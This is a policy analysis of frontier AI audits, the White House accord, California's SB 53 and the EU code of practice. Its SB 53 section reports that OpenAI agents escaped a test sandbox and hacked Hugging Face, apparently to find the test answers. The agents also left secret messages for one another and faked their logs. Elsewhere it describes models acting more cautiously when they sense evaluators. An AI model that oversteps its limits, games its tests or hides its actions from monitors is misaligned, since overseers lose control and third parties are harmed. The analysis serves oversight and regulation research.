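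By AAL-3, the auditors follow release decisions as the company makes them. They also account for its computing power, which would expose a large training run that the company hadn't mentioned. They might find that employees have spent months using a model that never had a hacking test. If the company replied that "deployment" means release to customers, the auditors would have found an ambiguity in the requirement that a reader of the policy could easily miss.

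Auditors assume that the monitoring works until AAL-4, where they also test it by looking for tampered logs and altered hardware, inspecting data centres without warning, and offering rewards to whistleblowers.

AAL-2 is probably enough in most cases to find out whether a standard is workable, because staff who found a rule confusing or had no time to follow it may be glad to explain the problem to an auditor. The higher levels are needed when the company has a strong reason to lie.

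### What outside assessments lacked

Brundage and colleagues compared outside assessments of AI at the end of 2025 with mature practice in fields such as aviation, food safety and finance. They found seven areas of weakness:

- **Access:** Most evaluators could use only what ordinary users can.
- **Scope:** They concentrated on models and seldom examined how companies made decisions.
- **Rigour:** The quality of methods and the effort behind them varied widely.
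- **Standardisation:** Each evaluator worked under its own confidential contract.
- **Monitoring:** Assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators back in.
- **Reporting:** Companies often left out the methods, and sometimes even the evaluator's name.
- **Scale and independence:** Only a few developers took part, and evaluators relied on their goodwill.

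To keep findings current, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and software would continuously monitor for changes in how a system behaves. If a change undermined an earlier conclusion, that conclusion would automatically lapse.

### The White House accord

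On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord that includes a commitment to outside auditors. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the administration had previously distrusted many AI evaluators because of their ideological leanings. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

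National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control in the one-page document. First, a company monitors its models during training and deployment, tracking their abilities and their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from the internal team and the auditor.

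This structure resembles bank auditing, but the accord lacks most of the details that make bank audits useful. It names no auditors, sets no technical standards for their work and gives no agency the job of supervising them. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also specifies no common testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts some of this freedom as an advantage. Companies can choose an auditor without a government licence, which avoids the usual problems of licensing, and the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish companies that break public promises. The accord requires a company's controls to be "robust", but the Cato Institute points out that nobody has the job of deciding whether they are. An auditor could therefore report that controls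 work as the company designed them, even if the design is poor.

The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House published a timetable after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the timetable.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors how safe its models are |
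| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Companies must therefore hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls the auditors are meant to assess. An auditor who starts in December can test models, inspect existing safeguards and check whether the company follows its published framework, but can't yet report whether the company meets the minimum standards, because they haven't been set.

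Hiring auditors early could improve the standards. If a draft calls for "adequate monitoring", an auditor can point out that nobody could check this and suggest a number or a required record. But the auditor might then have to judge rules it helped to write. SaferAI faced a similar problem when it scored G42's framework after helping to draft it. Having one firm advise on the standards and another audit against them would avoid this, if enough qualified firms were available.

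The boards' timetable is even tighter. A committee meeting on 31 January could be reviewing compliance with standards the company adopted that day. It could confirm that the team, the auditor and the standards existed, but it would have almost no record of whether staff had followed the standards.

The auditor's role is also unclear. The September accord called for an assessment of each company's controls, but the December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company could read this as a request for more model testing and buy something close to an AAL-1 audit. Checking whether controls work throughout the company would take at least AAL-2. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet every date in the timetable without receiving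 any audit findings.

### Britain starts with practice

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 12 October 2026, sets out a plan to work out good practice with developers first. The results could later inform formal technical standards, but the institute is not seeking to impose requirements itself. It wants new practices partly because risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model, before the usual pre-release tests.

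This order makes it easier to find out whether a practice is workable before anyone writes it into a standard. If developers try a new way of monitoring AI agents during training and it produces thousands of false alarms, the institute can drop or change it. But developers may prefer practices they already follow, which would make the exercise partly circular, like the Berkeley test.

The institute also depends on developers for access. It sees models before release under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In September the institute disclosed that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. News outlets reported that month that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. In October the British AI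 minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, and he acknowledged that a country reliant on other people's technology cannot count on permanent access.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that needs a company's permission to work has a reason not to upset that company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the companies "have all the bargaining power". For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release but received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall.

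Auditors can depend on AI companies for more than payment. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it benefits from free use of their products and access to unreleased models, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest than METR because it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies.

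Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors working inside a company will find it hard to criticise staff they have befriended over Friday drinks. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo also thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because someone who receives a million documents can accomplish no more than someone who receives none. It is hard for auditors to have plenty of contact with staff while keeping their distance. Rotating the auditors might help, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

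More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to protect auditors' independence. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and pay that does not depend on their findings. They also want AI companies not to own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them. The condition on other business would seem to rule out Accenture's current arrangement. Finally, the signatories want each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would reduce what a company could gain by influencing just one.

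Brundage and colleagues would go further. They propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. From AAL-3 upwards, they would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent huge accounting scandals, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in the same position, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

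Governments could also do this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres help assess the government's classified tests of AI cyber capabilities. These centres don't depend on developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. Mint's *AI oversight* makes a similar case for Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no commercial conflicts and an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. Public funding removes commercial pressure but may bring political pressure, as the reported dispute over British access illustrates.

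### Too few people

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate frontier AI, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because auditors can't properly judge work that none of them understands. Six companies are now due to hire auditors in the same month. They will probably find it harder to recruit enough qualified people than to pay for the audits, even at $1 million or more each.

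Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in specialists in fields such as biology or computer security from other organisations, and remain responsible for the overall conclusion. They also suggest automating routine checks and setting up an accreditation programme with different certificates for different kinds of work.

Commercial audit firms could add many staff quickly, but people who can check a company's password policy may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another professional auditor, argues that rules for auditors would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers' firms sell audits and could benefit from rules that keep competitors out, but the writers are right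 that a company free to choose any auditor may choose the cheapest or the least demanding. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit overseer modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Efforts to increase the number of auditors partly conflict with efforts to keep them independent of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies. A strict ban on such ties would leave even fewer auditors. For now, it may be more sensible to forbid financial conflicts of interest and require auditors to disclose personal ones.

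### Immature tests

An auditor can confirm that a company ran its safety test on time and still not know whether the test was any good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse when evaluators move from single models to systems and groups of agents, because these have more sources of variation.

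Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August, Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

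Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both deliberate tests, which can create rare situations, and samples of real use, which can show whether those tests were realistic.

Shared methods would also help. In July, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from an international network of government institutes. The network's members come from nine countries and the European Union, and they are still discussing how to evaluate AI agents.

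Weak tests are less of a problem for audits of procedure. Even without a perfect measure of hacking ability, an auditor can establish whether a committee met before the release it was supposed to approve. Audits are therefore more reliable as tests of whether people can follow a standard than as evidence that following it keeps anyone safe.

### Secrets

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information from auditors. Leaked model weights could help a rival or a hostile government, and leaked details of safeguards could help people get around them. The law may also restrict what some auditors can see, for example through export controls on what companies share with foreign nationals.

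Other industries already have ways to limit the risks of sharing secrets. Before a merger, a "clean team" can study the other company's secrets while staying out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work on company premises, giving them monitored computers, and dividing an audit so that no team sees everything. Software can also let auditors run tests without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

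Publishing the findings is harder. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies and be free to publish what they find. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such right defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question". Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how much a company can remove on commercial grounds without rejecting the assessment's conclusion.

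Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary or redacted version. The board committees in the White House accord could fill part of this role, although directors also have a duty to the company. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it. For example, an auditor might doubt that tests had taken place if the developer would not show the logs. They also want independent mediation to settle disputes quickly.

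## California's and the EU's rules in their first years

California has legally required large AI developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks since 1 January 2026. In the EU, duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. These laws apply to every large developer, including those that would never volunteer for a trial or agree to an audit. They are therefore the largest test so far of whether rules for frontier AI are workable, though officials keep much of the evidence confidential.

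### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

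A company's duties depend on how much computing it uses to train a model and on its revenue. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
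|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish a summary of each new model's catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | No | Yes |
| Face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

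The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of unreleased model weights. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

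Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries that companies send to the state.

### Which companies the law reaches

*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 10 November 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. According to the report, how well this works depends partly on which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how information about incidents is sorted. The report also argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and check claims. Carnegie Endowment discloses that one of the 13 writers has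 since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

The revenue test spares small companies, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Suppose two developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One has revenue of $600 million and the other $400 million. Only the first has to publish a framework, even if both models are equally good at hacking. The smaller developer must still report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the Attorney General could not use it against a smaller one that failed to report one. The legislature acknowledged in the bill that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then have to pass another law.

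The computing threshold is precise, but a developer can cross it after the original training run, because the total includes any later reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on later training reaches 1.1 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold. Outsiders can't check the total unless the developer publishes both figures.

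From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions. Legislators told it to consider whether a company can work out in advance if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### Why vague promises are safer

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, but sets no minimum standard for the approach. Large developers therefore write their own rules, and the state can fine them for breaking those rules.

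California's rules can expose a developer to more legal risk for making a specific public promise than for making a vague one. Suppose one developer promises to give outside experts at least 20 working days to test every new model for hacking ability, while another promises "appropriate external testing where warranted". Both release ten models in a year and give the experts only five days with three of them. The Attorney General can compare the first developer's promise with its testing dates and seek up to $3 million. To fine the second developer, the state would have to prove that five days was inappropriate.

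A simple formula gives the same result. If *n* is the number of lapses, *q* the chance that the state discovers and proves each one, and *F* the fine, the expected cost is

*n* × *q* × *F*

With three lapses and a fine of $1 million each, the expected cost is $1.5 million if *q* is 50% and $150,000 if *q* is 5%. Vague wording lowers *q* even if the company's conduct stays the same.

The law's exception for honest mistakes makes this worse. It protects statements about risk or compliance that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, but it does not protect failures to comply with the framework. A company that honestly misread its own precise promise could therefore still have to pay.

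The incentive is limited because one maximum fine is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that could face it, and a company may gain more than that from customers who value a clear commitment. But a company can remove a commitment it no longer likes. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The law requires a company to publish a justification for such a change, but not a persuasive one.

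OpenAI has already relied on unclear wording in its own framework to answer an alleged violation. In February, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

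OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

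Better drafting would have settled only part of this dispute. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. Even someone who accepted its reading of the framework could not have confirmed that the safeguards were unnecessary. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and there is no public ruling on who was right.

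### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. They exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July.

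Jonathan Snow, a state official, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What happens | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights | It results in death or bodily injury |
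| A catastrophic risk materialises | It causes harm |
| A developer loses control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody got hurt.

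The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so only the category on deception could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the attack against each of that category's conditions. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The incident arguably fell outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the attack did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

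Because all three conditions must hold, doubts about each one compound. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each condition has a 70% chance of applying, independent of the others. The chance that all three apply is then 0.7³, or about 34%, so the lawyer could reasonably advise against reporting even though each condition is probably met.

In late August, after Snow had testified, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it does not settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. The state didn't change its position, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

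Arnold and Llerena object that the rule is backwards. A company often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous, but one of the main reasons to require a report is to prompt that investigation. New York's and Illinois's laws define these incidents identically, so they have the same problem.

The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to cover how secure the test environment was, how long staff took to notice the attack, or whether they had missed earlier warnings.

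The reporting deadline is also unclear. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the law does not define "discover" and advises companies to define it themselves. If the period starts with the first strange log entry, the deadline may pass before anyone understands what happened. If it starts when an investigation ends, a company can gain time by investigating slowly. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack.

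### Who checks the companies

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

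The state gets some information that the public doesn't. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts a confidential portal for incident reports and summaries of risk assessments on internally used models. Large developers send the summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choice. But they have to summarise only the assessments they carry out, and SB 53 sets no minimum quality for these. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward a company for assessing its models less thoroughly, since it then has less to report.

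Outside investigators depend on the company's permission. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face incident, but only activity from 26 June to 13 July. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

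Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press's *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that last-minute changes left out most people who work for AI companies. An engineer who trains models and hears that a colleague skipped a safety test might not qualify.

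"Illusion" is a slight overstatement, because SB 53 preserves an older California law that protects other employees who report violations. But the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must set up is only for the narrower group, and the engineer may not know which law applies before deciding whether to speak up.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by then, according to the complaint. If both figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. These weren't necessarily successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

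The suit relies on older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for unfair competition and one for public nuisance. The state is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times the penalty for one violation in this suit.

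The remedies may explain the choice. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek money from a developer that breaks its framework, but does not provide for a court order making the developer change how it tests models. Letting agents attack another company also does not in itself violate SB 53. The state would have to show that OpenAI had broken its framework, misled people or failed to report something it was required to report. A state official had already testified that the attack was not reportable.

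OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state accuses it of stonewalling the investigation, so the two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed.

### California's proposed repairs

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill. It said its own new safeguards had come at "great cost" and had delayed research. This suggests that the measures are feasible for a rich company, but it is little evidence about smaller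 ones. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said the extra rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from competitors who can't afford them.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent audits and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September he also ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require independent verification of companies' frameworks and to make more loss-of-control incidents reportable.

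The recommendations came out two months later. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they call for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline safety standards. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies rather than let companies choose their own. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

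A state baseline would remove much of the advantage of vague wording. If every large developer had to give outside testers 20 days, a company could no longer protect itself by promising "appropriate" testing. But the state would have to write requirements that are measurable and worth meeting, which developers have struggled to do. A 48-hour deadline would also make defining "discover" more urgent.

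These are recommendations, and legislators can't introduce bills based on them until 7 December. Still, California has identified serious faults in its rules within a year of applying them. A major incident was needed to expose how narrow the reporting rule is, although the harm requirements were already in the statute for anyone to read.

### The EU's safety and security chapter

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models four main duties: evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The code of practice sets out a process for meeting these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the code's safety and security chapter works.

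A provider must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the estimate with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process before release.

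For cyberattacks, a provider might describe how criminals could use its model to shut down a hospital's computers. It would test the model on the necessary hacking tasks, estimate the chance of a successful attack and the likely harm to patients, and compare the result with its limit. The limit must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for the provider to accept more risk just because a launch date is near.

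Under the EU's code, as in California, the provider chooses how much risk is acceptable, but the code specifies much more of the method. That should make compliance easier to check, though the method also includes risk estimates of a kind that companies have rarely published. CSET considers the code's safety and security chapter far stricter than industry practice, so current practice can't show that the chapter is feasible.

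In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025), a policy officer at the EU's AI Office, calls the chapter's compute threshold a crude proxy that could cover many more companies than the drafters intended. The chapter applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its drafters expected it to cover 5–15 providers, but about 33 models exceeded the threshold in July 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models. The Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act.

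OpenAI and Mistral were early signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's later list of signatories also included Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Because Meta did not sign, it may face closer scrutiny of how it complies with the AI Act.

### What the AI Office receives

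Signatories prepare two main documents. The safety and security framework explains how the company assesses risk, what level it accepts and how it will stay below that level. The model report explains how a particular model complies and why its remaining risks are acceptable. The company sends the report to the AI Office when it releases the model or shortly afterwards. It must also report serious incidents and sometimes arrange an outside evaluation.

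Under the code, companies publish summaries of these documents only if the model may pose more risk than others already on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Most of the evidence about whether the chapter is workable therefore goes to the AI Office.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, interview staff, evaluate models and require safeguards. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and, in extreme cases, order a model off the market. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The threat is credible only if the AI Office has enough technical staff to find fault with a company's report. In 2025, Prović was unsure that the office could recruit them or withstand pressure from the US government.

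The AI Accountability Lab could count missing training-data summaries because companies have to publish them. It could not have counted missing safety reports, because the public cannot tell a report that a company never filed from one the AI Office is keeping confidential.

Companies can also avoid scrutiny of a model by not offering it in Europe. Lidiard and colleagues (2026) note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* that frontier AI companies have sometimes delayed new models there or not released them at all. A company might delay a model because it found the rules hard to follow, but it could equally have commercial reasons or be trying to put pressure on regulators.

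### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, one reason it gave was that the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities responsible for enforcement. It wanted the duties to begin once standards or other guidance were available, or on the two dates at the latest. The proposal was also part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

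Without standards, the maker of a recruitment tool has to guess what the Act means by data with "appropriate statistical properties". If a later standard calls for different measurements, the company may have to repeat the work. A regulator would also struggle to punish it for a reasonable guess.

The EU had anticipated the same problem with general-purpose models. Prović explains that European standards bodies can take years to write detailed standards, which was too slow for duties that began in August 2025. Independent experts therefore drafted the code in eleven months. For high-risk systems, the EU moved the deadline instead.

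The postponement is good evidence that European officials doubted whether companies could comply on time, but it doesn't show that companies had tried and failed, because the duties never took effect. The delay will have fixed a timing problem if standards arrive before December 2027. But if those standards are too vague to apply, the EU will still have the same problem three years after the Act came into force.

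### What each system lets people see

| Evidence | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A company's framework | Public, apart from redactions | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary only in limited cases |
| Risk assessment for a new model | Public summary | Detailed report to the AI Office, with a public summary only in limited cases |
| Risk assessment for internal use | Confidential summary to the state | Covered where the code requires assessment during development |
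| Incidents | Confidential reports, with anonymised and aggregated information from 2027 | Reports to the AI Office |

California's system is better than the EU's at exposing contradictions quickly. The Midas Project made its allegation within about a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release because it could compare OpenAI's public framework with the model's public safety report. In the EU, the AI Office could go further and ask for the tests behind OpenAI's judgement about autonomy. But if the office missed the discrepancy or did nothing about it, outsiders would be much less likely to find out.

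Neither system guarantees that the public will hear about an incident soon. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack three days after the last action its investigators recovered, and OpenAI followed five days later. Even if SB 53 had covered the attack and OpenAI had discovered it on the final day, the company could have waited until 28 July to report it confidentially to the state. The public learned sooner because the victim chose to disclose the attack. When an agent escapes and damages only its developer's own systems, there may be nobody outside the company to disclose it.

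California's first annual report on incidents is due from January 2027. It will combine individual reports and remove companies' names, so readers may not be able to tell whether five incidents came from one developer or five. It could also list no incidents, even though one company allegedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times during the year it covers.

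## What the gaps mean and how the tests compare

A low score can be as hard to interpret as an annual report that lists no incidents. A developer can score zero on a criterion for at least five reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another.

| Cause of the zero | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't follow the practice | Nobody audits the safety team's work | Pressure from customers and investors, or a legal duty |
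| It follows the practice but hasn't disclosed it | A confidential programme to detect insider threats | A duty to disclose, or an auditor who can see the records |
| The requirement is unclear | A promise to "empower" safety teams | New wording that specifies what evidence is enough |
| Nobody knows a method that would satisfy it | Proof that a model has no hidden objective | Research, and a more modest rule in the meantime |
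| The requirement doesn't fit the developer | Protection of model weights at a company that trains no models | A rule that applies only to the relevant companies |

Several of these causes can affect a single set of scores. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

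Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Some signatories develop few models or none, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them. Others may have had good security but kept the details private, since they hadn't promised to publish them. The rest may have had weak security.

A poor fit can also raise a score. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

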